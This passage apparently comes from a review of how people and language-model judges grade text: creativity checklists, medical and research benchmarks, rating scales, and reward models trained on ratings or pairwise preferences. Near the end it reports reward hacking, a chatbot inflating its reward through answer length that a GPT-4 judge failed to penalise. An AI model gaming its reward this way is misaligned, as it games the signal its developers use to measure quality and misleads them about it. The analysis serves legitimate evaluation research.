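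Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite Amabile's technique as a basis for their test. They kept its reliance on experts, using them both to write the questions and to answer them. But they gave the experts criteria, whereas the other main feature of Amabile's technique is that experts judge without any. The two methods differ in the unit, the scale and the instructions.

Agreement is especially important in Amabile's method because experts who give similar ratings without common instructions presumably share a standard, although they may also share a prejudice. Averaging over a panel makes the result more stable, and the formula for Cronbach's alpha applies to judges as it does to clinical stations. If the average correlation between pairs of judges is 0.3, alpha is 0.68 for a panel of five and 0.81 for a panel of ten. A panel can therefore have a high alpha even when pairs of its members agree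 only weakly.

Chakrabarty and colleagues warn that hindsight, personal taste and expectations bias people's judgements of creativity. Choosing the panel is also difficult, because many successful writers earn their living in other jobs and the line between expert and amateur is unclear. Both problems affect the 14 questions as much as a single rating.

After answering the questions, the experts ranked the stories, which provides the closest thing to a direct comparison. GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 had similar checklist averages, 3.9 and 4.2, but Claude's stories were nearly twice as likely to come second in the ranking. The experts may have responded to something the questions left out, such as voice. A ranking can also turn a small but consistent difference into a clear order. However, this was not a test of Amabile's technique, because the experts ranked the stories by preference and had just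 answered 14 questions about each.

### What a total can hide

GPT-4 and Claude have nearly the same total score but differ widely on single questions. GPT-4 passed the one about clichés 44 per cent of the time and Claude 19 per cent, while on coherence GPT-4 passed 33 per cent of the time and Claude 56 per cent. A developer would need these separate results, rather than the totals, to choose GPT-4 for fresh ideas or Claude for a story that holds together.

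Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, examined the same problem in Korean argumentative essays. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature marked six school students' essays and 24 by language models. Their rubric had 16 criteria worth 100 points in all. The criteria were graded, so the study bears on adding up separate marks and says little about yes-or-no answers. Park and Han measured agreement with the intraclass correlation:

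| Score | Average of three readers | One reader |
|---|---|---|
| Total | .821 | .605 |
| Creativity of content | .405 | .185 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | .231 | .091 |

The readers broadly agreed on the essays' total scores (.821) but hardly at all on how natural the Korean sounded, which the .821 alone does not show.

The models also scored higher in total, averaging 71.79 against the students' 53.44. Spelling and an appropriate formal register together accounted for 8.19 points of the 18.35-point gap, and every reader gave every model essay full marks for spelling. The students averaged 4.44 on creativity of content, while the averages for the four models ranged from 0.56 to 2.78. The students also scored higher on natural phrasing, but the readers agreed so little on these two criteria that the students' lead on both is uncertain.

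The study is small, and the readers were not neutral. They had helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from models, and they recorded a guess about each essay's source while marking it. The difference in agreement is still a good reason to report the parts alongside the total.

Weighting every question equally may also give fluency too much influence. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, had five people rate 200 short Persian literary texts, many only a sentence long, from 1 to 3 on several qualities and on overall creativity. Ratings of overall creativity had a rank correlation of 0.58 with originality, but only 0.29 with fluency and 0.25 with elaboration. If readers of short stories judge creativity similarly, a total with five fluency questions and three originality questions gives the most weight to fluency, which matters less to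 them than originality.

### Language models as judges

An expert takes about half an hour and costs about $20 per story, so Chakrabarty and colleagues also tried the three language models as judges. They told each model to collect evidence, such as details that appeal to the five senses, and then answer yes or no. The models' average kappas against the majority of the three experts were 0.016 for GPT-3.5, 0.035 for GPT-4 and −0.006 for Claude 1.3, which is no better than chance. GPT-4 did best on the question about clichés, with a kappa of 0.31.

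Later models have done somewhat better as judges. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave the original prompts to ten models and checked how often their total scores ranked two stories with the same plot in the same order as the experts did. The best four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, matched the experts' order 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

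Li and colleagues then had the judge compare a model's story with the *New Yorker* original on each of the 14 questions, using a five-step scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". The judge made each comparison twice, once with the stories in each order, and a story passed if it was on average no more than slightly worse than the original. This raised Claude 3.5 to 75 per cent. Three model stories for each of 12 plots give only 36 pairs, so the gain over 64 per cent is about four pairs. Li and colleagues also chose the pass mark that best matched the experts' rankings, which may inflate the result.

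Their tests of the scale are suggestive at most. The five-step scores matched the experts' rankings better when converted to pass or fail than when left as raw numbers. When they varied the number of steps with another judge, Qwen2-72B, the rank correlation with the experts was −0.07 for three steps, 0.22 for five and 0.01 for seven. There is no obvious reason for five steps to work better than both three and seven, and with so few stories the differences may be due to chance.

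Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, tested GPT-5 on the harder task of predicting a particular expert's answers. They used five of the more subjective questions and gave it one example of that expert's answers. Its answers correlated with the expert's at 0.24. It found only 26 per cent of the expert's yeses, and 57 per cent of its own yeses were right. The small models they trained reached correlations of 0.52 to 0.61, but the comparison looks uneven because those models also received a score whose formula includes the expert's written explanation, which usually reveals the verdict.

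In the Persian study, seven language-model judges, including GPT-5, agreed moderately well with people on originality, with an average rank correlation of about 0.40 for both human and model texts. For overall creativity, the correlation was 0.34 on human texts and 0.20 on model texts. Language-model judges may therefore do better when asked about one quality than when asked for an overall verdict, at least when a model wrote the text, although they did worst on another single quality, attractiveness, at 0.07. Showing the judges examples, pooling their votes and having them debate did not consistently improve the results.

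### The same questions on a ten-point scale

In *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, Liu, Bahja and Lee (2026) rewrote all 14 questions as ratings from 1 to 10. For example, the question of whether the handling of time feels appropriate and balanced became a rating of how appropriate and balanced it feels. A 10 means control good enough for publication, a 6 means mixed results, and a 1 means the quality is essentially absent or harms the story. Three language models rated stories of 4,000 to 8,000 words, answering each question separately so that one answer would be less likely to influence another.

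One of the judges, a Qwen3 model, gave a 10 in 93 per cent of cases, so it used the scale hardly more than a judge that answers yes to nearly everything. Liu and colleagues dropped it and kept the other two, whose most common ratings were 8 and 7. The intraclass correlation for the average of those two judges was only 0.206, which implies about 0.11 for either alone.

Liu and colleagues wanted the ratings as training material. They combined the two judges' comments into reviews of 263,911 stories and trained smaller models to produce such reviews. Models that wrote only the final review finished almost every time, but those that also learned to write out the judges' reasoning first failed to finish 9 to 14 per cent of the time, mostly because they got stuck repeating themselves. About 96 per cent of these loops occurred on three questions that called for lists, most often the one about pacing.

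The low agreement between the two judges cannot be attributed to the ten-point scale, because Liu and colleagues also changed the judges and the stories. They collected no human ratings and did not have the same judges answer the yes-or-no versions. To isolate the effect of the scale, the same experts would have to answer both versions for the same stories, preferably several stories by one author or model.

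## Expert-written criteria in medical and research benchmarks

The 14 creativity questions are the same for every story, but in medicine and research, experts often write new criteria for each task, because a good answer about chest pain has little in common with a good answer about a sprained ankle. Developers use these criteria in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models.

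### Physicians' criteria in HealthBench

For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, physicians wrote weighted criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. The language model GPT-4.1 marks whether a response meets each criterion, and the weights of the criteria met determine the response's score. Developers also use HealthBench to test whether training on rubrics has improved a model.

OpenAI checked the judge against physicians, who gave yes-or-no verdicts on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed these 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged the same response on the same criterion.

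The judge reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. Macro-F1 starts with a separate F1 score for each possible verdict. For "yes", precision is the share of the judge's yeses that match the physicians' verdicts, and recall is the share of the physicians' yeses that the judge also gave. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. On HealthBench, 77 per cent of the physicians' verdicts were "yes". A judge that always returned "yes" would agree with 77 per cent of them, but its macro-F1 would be about 0.44, the average of 0.87 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A judge that returned "yes" at random 77 per cent of the time would get 0.50.

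OpenAI reported that the judge agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, between 55 and 75 per cent of the time. The judge is therefore roughly as good as a second physician, but physicians are not a very reliable standard. In Borgohain and Mariathas's data, physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of cases and so agreed on 77.5 per cent. This is slightly above OpenAI's range, presumably because OpenAI calculated agreement differently. Because so many answers were yes, physicians would agree about 65 per cent of the time by chance, which puts kappa at about 0.36. That is close to the average for the short-story questions (0.41), so medical criteria don't guarantee high agreement.

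Differences in physicians' strictness accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts, and differences in how easy the criteria were to meet accounted for another 15.8 per cent. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8 per cent as case-by-case noise and conclude that the limit on agreement is largely built into the task. But their statistical model has no term for differences between responses, so the remainder also includes real differences in quality that both physicians noticed. The physicians' disagreement rate implies that these quality differences make up roughly a fifth of all the variation, and that disagreement about the same response makes up about 60 per cent.

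The wording of the criteria explained little of the disagreement. Physicians disagreed slightly more over criteria that called for a value judgement, but this accounted for only about 1 per cent of the disagreement. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation was ambiguous or lacked necessary context. Genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Benchmark designers may therefore gain more from adding missing context to the conversations than from rewording the criteria, although missing information explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement.

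HealthBench has no graded version for comparison. *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes a Google project that compared precise yes-or-no questions with graded Likert scales in metabolic health, including diabetes and obesity. The yes-or-no questions produced higher agreement among experts, non-experts and automated judges, and took about half the time. However, they were also narrower and more numerous, so the two formats differed in how much each question covered as well as in how it was scored.

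### Two levels or three in ResearchRubrics

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) appears to isolate the effect of the rating scale. The benchmark has 101 research prompts, each with 20 to 43 criteria, which people wrote and reviewed without help from language models. The writers had strong backgrounds in science and technology and chose familiar topics, but were not specialists in the subject of each prompt. They gave each criterion a weight from −5 to 5, with negative weights for errors.

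Research systems from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity each wrote a report for every prompt. Nine human annotators and three language-model judges then marked each criterion as satisfied (1), partially satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0). Sharma and colleagues merged "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied" to get yes-or-no results. Macro-F1 between the human annotators and the model judges was 0.72 to 0.76 with two levels and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. The researchers conclude that "partial credit introduces ambiguity without improving discriminative power".

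Some of the difference arises because the macro-F1 expected by chance is lower with more levels. A judge that guesses at random, using each verdict as often as the annotators do, has an expected macro-F1 of 0.50 with two levels and 0.33 with three. The observed averages were 0.73 and 0.55, a gap of 0.18, compared with 0.17 between the chance scores. Corrected for chance, the averages are about 0.46 and 0.32.

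Merging also removes disagreements without changing anyone's mind. Suppose an annotator and a judge mark the same 100 criteria:

| Annotator's verdict | Judge: satisfied | Judge: partially | Judge: not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 37 | 9 | 4 |
| Partially satisfied | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Not satisfied | 4 | 6 | 20 |

These invented numbers give a macro-F1 of 0.55. After merging, the 12 cases in which one said "partially" and the other "not" count as agreement, and macro-F1 rises to 0.74. Both results are close to the real averages. The score rises even though the verdicts are the same and the merged data contain less information.

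Macro-F1 also counts every mismatch equally, whether "satisfied" is paired with "partially" or with "not". A version of Cohen's kappa that counts a one-step difference as half a disagreement gives 0.50 for the three-level verdicts in the example and 0.48 for the merged ones. Whether the third level hurts agreement can therefore depend on how the researcher counts one-step differences. To find out whether people answer yes-or-no questions more consistently, Sharma and colleagues would have had to collect yes-or-no answers separately, since an annotator who can't choose "partially" might sometimes say yes.

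Agreement doesn't measure discriminative power, which is the ability of a score to separate better reports from worse ones. The systems' scores come closer to testing it:

| System | Three levels | Two levels | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.677 | 0.615 | 7,519 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.664 | 0.597 | 6,270 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 0.566 | 0.487 | 1,829 |

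The three systems rank in the same order either way, and merging slightly widens the gaps between them, which gives the claim some support. But three systems are very few, and a wider gap is not necessarily more accurate. Perplexity's score fell the most after merging because it had received the most partial credit. If a criterion requires three side effects of a drug, a report that names two and a report that names none both get a no. Sharma and colleagues did not ask experts which whole reports they preferred, so their data can't show whether partial credit helps to identify better reports.

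The order also matches the average length of the reports. Within both Gemini's and OpenAI's reports, longer ones scored somewhat higher (correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28). Sharma and colleagues suggest that longer reports cover more of the criteria, much as the clinical checklists reward thoroughness. They note that to separate the effects of length and content, an experiment would need to vary length while holding the information constant.

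The wording of the criteria affected agreement much more here than among HealthBench's physicians. Short examples raised macro-F1 by 0.01 to 0.04. When a language model expanded each criterion to about 100 words, two-level macro-F1 fell to between 0.51 and 0.56, hardly better than guessing. The model was instructed to add any missing information, so the expanded criteria may have included requirements that the annotators had never been asked to check.

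### Whole deliverables in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, asked professionals to compare whole pieces of work. It covers 44 occupations, including accountants, nurses and lawyers, and its tasks come from people with an average of 14 years' experience. Each task calls for a deliverable such as a spreadsheet or a legal memo, and a professional takes about seven hours on average to produce one. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled deliverables by models and by a human professional, and explained their choices.

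Two experts agreed 70.8 per cent of the time, and an automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with experts 65.7 per cent of the time. Two graders who picked opposite winners counted as no agreement, and a grader who picked a winner when the other called a tie counted as half agreement. A grader who called every comparison a tie would therefore score at least 50 per cent.

The 70.8 per cent agreement between experts that Patwardhan and colleagues reported is not corrected for chance. Two experts who answered independently, with the same overall shares of wins, ties and losses, would agree at least 50 per cent of the time, so the corrected figure is at most about 0.42. Physicians' agreement on single HealthBench criteria was about 0.36. The tasks and statistics differ too much to rank the two results, but agreement was not clearly lower among experts judging whole deliverables than among experts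 answering yes-or-no questions.

GDPval's automated grader matched experts less closely on output from the stronger OpenAI models, which may reflect a preference for text from related models. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reuses the GDPval tasks with newer judges that see a rubric but still compare whole deliverables. It reports exact agreement of 72.3 to 77.2 per cent between pairs of its three language-model judges. Those figures don't measure how well the judges match professionals.

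Blinding was also imperfect. Experts could have guessed which work came from a model, because outputs from OpenAI's models often contained em dashes, Claude's were often in the first person, and Grok's sometimes included the name "Grok".

Comparing whole pieces of work lets experts consider things that nobody listed in advance. Their explanations show that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they failed to follow instructions. A loss doesn't show how bad the work was, so Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts grade a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables. The most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", about 29 per cent of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23 per cent the new expert thought the model's work was better after all.

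### Rating scales for language-model judges

A developer who wants graded verdicts from a language model also has to choose a rating scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models rate 150 items on three scales. The items were drawn equally from six benchmarks, covering sentence similarity, toxic language, moral choices, truthfulness, news summaries and open-ended questions. The intraclass correlation between the average human rating and the average model rating was 0.853 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.840 from 0 to 100 and 0.805 from 0 to 10.

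All the raters could use fractions, so they could express the same opinion as 3.5 out of 5 or 7 out of 10. The study therefore tests how people and models respond to the range of numbers, not whether more categories help. It also has no yes-or-no condition.

Pooling six kinds of task raises all three correlations, much as mixing *New Yorker* and model stories raised agreement about creativity. On the 0-to-5 scale, the correlation was 0.905 for sentence similarity but only 0.582 for news summaries and 0.517 for open-ended questions. The 0-to-10 scale did best on the open-ended questions, with a correlation of 0.570. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items, so chance could explain both this exception and much of the advantage of 0 to 5 on the other tasks.

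*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared four rating scales using ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated the sentiment and toxicity of single sentences, which people had already rated from 1 to 7. When the models' ratings were converted to that scale, the average error was 0.44 points for the finer scales (0 to 1 with decimals, and 0 to 100) and 0.55 for the coarser ones (1 to 7, and −3 to 3).

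Part of that advantage probably arises because the human standard was an average of ratings from 10 to 15 people, such as 5.4, which a judge restricted to whole numbers from 1 to 7 can't match exactly. Judges using the −3-to-3 scale also overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect that models interpret its zero as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the range. With that scale excluded, changing the numbers moved toxicity ratings by only about 0.07 points.

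In a separate test, the same models were given the correct answers to 600 difficult exam questions and marked responses as correct or incorrect. They were right 96.5 per cent of the time, measured against a standard that came mostly from their own consensus. With the shortest instructions, 81.3 per cent of their mistakes were wrong answers marked as correct, compared with 52.4 per cent with the longest. Strictness can therefore still affect yes-or-no verdicts, even when the correct answer is known. On the 47 questions where the models disagreed most, replacing one model with another changed the verdict 36.5 per cent of the time.

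A developer can't simply adopt a 0 to 5 or 0 to 100 scale for judging poems. Lay readers can rate whether a sentence is toxic, and averaging their ratings gives a sensible standard. But when two poetry editors disagree, their average may describe a taste that neither holds. None of the raters in these studies judged craft as specialists. The studies' one consistent warning is that the choice of scale and instructions matters more on subjective tasks.

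### What each format buys in a benchmark

With a checklist, people do most of the work before any system is marked. Sharma and colleagues report spending over 2,800 hours on their benchmark, or about 28 hours per prompt, after which a language model can mark each new system with little further human work. For GDPval, experts made 1,980 comparisons per model, each taking over an hour, so testing another model to the same standard would take about 2,000 hours. The automated grader avoids that work, but OpenAI doesn't regard it as a full substitute for experts.

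Checklists also show where a system fails. About half of the failures on ResearchRubrics involved unstated requirements or the synthesis of information, a pattern that a single overall score would hide. Comparisons of whole deliverables give less detail unless experts explain their judgements, but they have no maximum score, so they can separate two reports that a checklist would score equally because both meet every criterion.

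Checklists and holistic ratings can both rank models without being very accurate on any single item, because random mistakes largely cancel over hundreds of tasks. A consistent preference for length or for a particular model's style does not cancel. A checklist can also leave out much of what makes a report good and still rank models correctly, as long as better reports tend to meet more of its criteria. This is more likely to hold when the models haven't been trained to meet those criteria.

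## Attribute ratings and pairwise choices in reward-model training

A reward model has to score text that nobody has judged, whereas a benchmark only has to rank finished models. The reward model can learn only from what the annotators recorded. For general-purpose chatbots, developers have mostly collected attribute ratings or choices between two responses.

### What each label carries

In an invented example, someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Response A gives sound advice but rambles. Response B is short and clear, but it tells the reader to wash the jumper hot, which shrinks wool. An annotator rates both from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

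| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Response B | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

If the annotator instead says that A is "much better", the label doesn't record that B was clearer, so the reward model gets no signal that A won on correctness despite its style. The label also omits how good either response was, as it did with the station poems. If the developer then keeps only which response won, the pair gets the same label as one in which A won because its layout was slightly neater.

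Ratings lose information too. An annotator may give two responses a 3 for helpfulness and still prefer one of them, and only a choice would record that preference. None of these labels shows where B went wrong, so the annotator would have to mark the sentence about washing the jumper hot to record that.

### Ratings and choices for the same responses

Most public datasets contain either ratings or choices, so comparing ratings with choices across datasets also means comparing different texts and annotators. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *HelpSteer2-Preference* by collecting both for the same responses. The project came from NVIDIA, and Scale AI supplied the annotators.

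Three to five annotators worked on each pair. They first rated both responses from 0 to 4 on the five attributes in the example. Then they chose the better response and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could declare both responses invalid but could not call a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences. They also explained their choices in about four sentences on average.

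The guidelines ranked instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Annotators were to choose "slightly better" when the two responses did not differ in instruction-following or correctness, and "much better" when one was correct and the other incorrect. The strength of a preference therefore also partly indicates what kind of fault decided it.

For each pair, Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar preference labels. They dropped the 10 per cent of pairs where even those three labels were far apart, and then the 22 per cent of the remainder where the average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs. Agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. Much of that rise is automatic, because the filter removes disagreements that lower kappa. A developer who filtered judgements of poetry this way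 might discard the pairs on which good editors differ.

The difference in helpfulness ratings between two responses correlated at 0.90 with the final preference. The same people rated the responses and then chose between them, which probably raised the correlation. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases.

### How training uses the labels

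With ratings, a reward model can learn by regression. It predicts a rating for each response, and training reduces the average squared error:

regression loss = average of (predicted rating − annotators' rating)²

With choices, the usual penalty is the one already described for the station poems, known as the Bradley-Terry loss. If d is the preferred response's lead in score and σ is the logistic function, the loss is −log σ(d). Wang and colleagues compared this with two versions that also use the strength of preference, m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

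margin loss = −log σ(d − m)

scaled loss = −m × log σ(d)

Suppose a reward model scores the rambling response 3 and the clear but harmful one 2. The annotator's helpfulness ratings were 3 and 0, so the squared errors are 0 and 4 and the regression loss is 2. If the model adds 1 to both scores, the regression loss rises to 5, while the three losses for choices stay the same. The table shows those losses for a "much better" pair when the model has the order right and when it has it badly wrong:

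| Loss | Preferred response leads by 1 | Preferred response trails by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.31 | 3.05 |
| Margin | 2.13 | 6.00 |
| Scaled | 0.94 | 9.15 |

The margin loss keeps pushing the scores apart when the lead is only 1, even though their order is right. The scaled loss gives that pair a low penalty and the serious mistake the highest. It is equivalent to training on a "much better" pair three times, so the strength of the preference sets the pair's weight rather than a target for the gap between the scores. Wang and colleagues add that people are more likely to mislabel slight preferences, which the scaled loss weights least.

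Regression scores also have a fixed meaning (for example, a 4 is a perfectly helpful response), so a developer can keep only texts above a chosen score. The best Bradley-Terry model in the study gave scores from about −33 to 3, and a single score means little without the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

### The matched comparison

Wang and colleagues trained all their reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. The scores are percentages of correct choices, averaged over four categories:

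| Labels used in training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ratings on five attributes | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Choices without strength | 91.5 |
| Choices, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Choices, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then choices with scaled loss | 93.7 |

Ratings and choices did about equally well in their best versions, scoring 93.0 and 92.7. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels. Recording the strength of each preference raised the score by 1.2 points with the scaled loss but did not raise it with the margin loss, so how the developer uses the extra information seems to matter as much as having it.

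These differences are small, and each score has a sampling error of about half a point. Wang and colleagues also reported the best of up to four saved versions of each model, judged by RewardBench score. The comparison isn't exactly matched either, because they dropped tied pairs from the choices, whereas regression can learn from two responses with the same rating.

The four attributes other than helpfulness did not improve the RewardBench score, even though Wang and colleagues chose the weights for all five attributes using that benchmark. The reason may be the benchmark more than the attributes, since RewardBench tests only whether a model can identify the better response.

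Training on helpfulness ratings first and choices second gave the best result in the table. To check whether the second round of training alone explained the gain, Wang and colleagues repeated it with pairs derived from the helpfulness ratings. That model scored 92.9, no better than training on ratings alone, so the annotators' actual choices seem to have added something that their ratings lacked. Moving the best model's weights further in the direction they had shifted during the second round raised its score to 94.1, the highest on the public leaderboard in October 2024.

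Combining ratings and pairwise choices can also help when no new choices are collected. In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) trained one language-model judge on ratings and another on pairs, then merged their weights. They report that the merged judge did better than judges trained on one format or on both at once. They made the pairs from responses already scored from 1 to 5, adding only written comparisons by GPT-4, so some of the benefit may come from learning two tasks or from the written comparisons.

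The annotators' explanations were less useful. Models that learned to write an explanation before naming the winner scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while models of the same kind that named only the winner scored 90.0. Wang and colleagues caution that the explanations were free-form and the dataset small. Still, collecting explanations did not by itself fix the weakness Wolfe sees in preference labels.

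### From reward model to chatbot

Wang and colleagues then used their best reward model to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct by reinforcement learning. They tested the trained model on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests for which a GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4. The score rose from 55.7 to 85.0, ahead of GPT-4o at 79.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 79.2.

That result cannot be credited to the format of the labels, because the score also depended on the training algorithm. With the same reward model, REINFORCE produced the 85.0 and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) only 58.6. The REINFORCE model's answers on another test were also 27 per cent longer than the original model's, and longer answers may have raised its score with the judge.

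In a smaller but more direct test of the labels, Wang and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. They trained one version on the annotators' choices and another on pairs derived from their helpfulness ratings. The version trained on choices scored 40.4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for response length, and the other scored 32.6. On Arena Hard they scored 52.8 and 47.7, both below the 55.7 the model scored before this training. Since the annotators and the pool of responses were the same, a chatbot seems to learn more from choices people made than from choices inferred from their ratings. However, the two sets of pairs were not identical, because ratings and choices produce ties on different pairs.

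### Newer data and harder tests

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), also from NVIDIA, call RewardBench "no longer relevant" because the best models were exceeding 95 per cent on it and some of its correct answers could be recognised by their formatting. They used RM-Bench instead, whose chat section includes wrong responses that differ from the right ones by as little as one word. The reward model that had topped RewardBench in 2024 scored 70.7 on RM-Bench.

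The new dataset has 40,476 pairs, more than four times as many as its predecessor. Over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions judged them. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. For each pair, annotators recorded which response they preferred, how strongly they preferred it, and why, in 10 to 50 words. They did not rate individual attributes. Wang and colleagues kept the scaled loss.

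Their best Bradley-Terry model scored 82.4 on RM-Bench. The same newer base model scored 77.3 when trained on the 2024 choices, so the new data account for only part of the improvement from 70.7.

They then used three of these reward models to train the same chatbot, which began with an Arena Hard score of 62.4:

| Data behind the reward model | RM-Bench | Arena Hard after training |
|---|---|---|
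| HelpSteer3, English parts | 79.9 | 87.0 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual part | 82.4 | 69.8 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 70.7 | 80.7 |

The reward model with the highest RM-Bench score produced the weakest chatbot. Response length may be one reason. When the wrong response was longer than the right one, the English reward model's accuracy fell from 84.6 to 59.8 per cent, while the multilingual model's fell only from 84.7 to 78.3. A chatbot that learns to write at length may score higher on Arena Hard, because language-model judges often favour longer answers. A one-point gap between label formats on a reward-model benchmark is therefore weak evidence of which format would produce the better chatbot.

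### Marking errors, and the cost of richer labels

An earlier study, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), asked annotators to show where a response went wrong. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk read answers of a few sentences to factual questions, marked irrelevant or repetitive passages and false statements, and noted missing information. For comparison, the same group of workers also judged whole answers in pairs.

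Both tasks took about six minutes per question and cost $1.65. In that time, a worker either marked the errors in one answer and rewrote it, or compared four answers, which make six pairs. Marking and rewriting gave a richer label at the same cost per question, but covered one answer instead of four. Wang and colleagues' 2024 study could not separate the cost of ratings from the cost of choices, because its annotators gave both in the same sitting.

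Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each type of error. The relevance model gave −1 after each part of a sentence if it detected an error and +1 if it didn't. The factual model gave a reward after each sentence, and the completeness model scored the whole answer. The first two models used yes-or-no classifications, much like a checklist applied to every segment of the text.

Workers then compared the resulting language model's answers to 200 questions with those of a model trained on preferences. They preferred the model trained on marked errors for 61 questions (30.5 per cent) and the other for 49 (24.5 per cent), with the rest tied. Chance could easily produce this difference. The model trained on marked errors had a clearer advantage in completeness, at 19.5 per cent to 9.5 per cent, and also made fewer factual errors. The richer labels reduced the faults they described,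 but it is uncertain whether they improved the answers overall.

The reward model trained on overall preferences was also weak. It predicted the workers' preferences correctly only 57.2 per cent of the time, compared with 70.9 per cent for the completeness model on its narrower task. Annotators also agreed less on overall preferences than on specific errors. Better preference data might have changed the result.

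The language model trained on marked errors also received rewards during an answer, rather than only at the end. A second experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that this timing alone can help. They trained a model to avoid toxic language, using the same automatic toxicity scorer in two ways. One version received a single reward for the whole text, and the other received a reward after each sentence for how much that sentence had changed the toxicity. The sentence rewards add up to the same total, apart from a constant, so both methods favour the same texts. Toxicity fell from 0.192 before training to 0.130 with a single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. Part of the benefit in the question-answering experiment may therefore come from the timing of the rewards, rather than from what the annotators recorded.

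Separate rewards also let the developer adjust the model's behaviour. When Wu and colleagues cut the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, answers became 46 per cent longer, and the reward models scored them as more factual and complete but less relevant. But the developer has to define suitable error types for each task and run several reward models during training.

Much of the cost of the NVIDIA data comes from asking several people about each pair, but the expense seems to have been worthwhile. When Wang and colleagues kept the pairs with large disagreements in the 2024 data, the RewardBench score of their combined model fell from 93.7 to 92.7. It fell to 92.3 when they also averaged all the annotations instead of the three most similar.

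### A small reward model trained on ratings

A reward model trained on ratings can be very small. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefBERT, which has 150 million parameters. It compares a response with a reference answer and predicts a quality rating from 1 to 5, rescaled to 0 to 1 for training. Like the NVIDIA regression models, it is trained with squared error.

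Li and colleagues describe the training labels as human ratings, but that is doubtful for part of the data. One of the two sources was the Prometheus collection, and Kim and colleagues report that commercial language models made the judgements in a matching test set.

Li and colleagues trained one copy of a three-billion-parameter chatbot with PrefBERT and another with a reward model that had learned from 80,000 preference pairs. GPT-4 rated the two chatbots almost equally, at 3.98 and 3.99 out of 5. Four of the researchers then rated answers to 150 prompts without seeing the models' names, and gave averages of 3.36 to the PrefBERT chatbot and 2.55 to the other. The 3.36 must be slightly off, because the averages for the three datasets behind it are all 3.5 or higher, but the gap is large either way.

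The chatbot trained on the preference-based reward wrote 710 words per answer on average, compared with 258 for the one trained with PrefBERT. Its reward had risen mainly with length, a case of reward hacking that GPT-4 failed to penalise and human readers disliked. The two reward models also differed in size and training texts, and only PrefBERT saw a reference answer, so the comparison does not show that ratings protect against reward hacking or that preferences encourage it. A reference of ordinary length may have been enough to discourage rambling.

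## Whole-text judgements of fiction as training data

Most of the preference data used to train chatbots is about whether an answer is correct, clear and useful. Training a model to write better fiction requires judgements of what makes a story good. Judgements of whole stories could work if people agree enough for a model to learn from them. Developers also have to choose whose judgements to use, since professional writers and casual readers often prefer different texts.

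### Votes on Reddit stories

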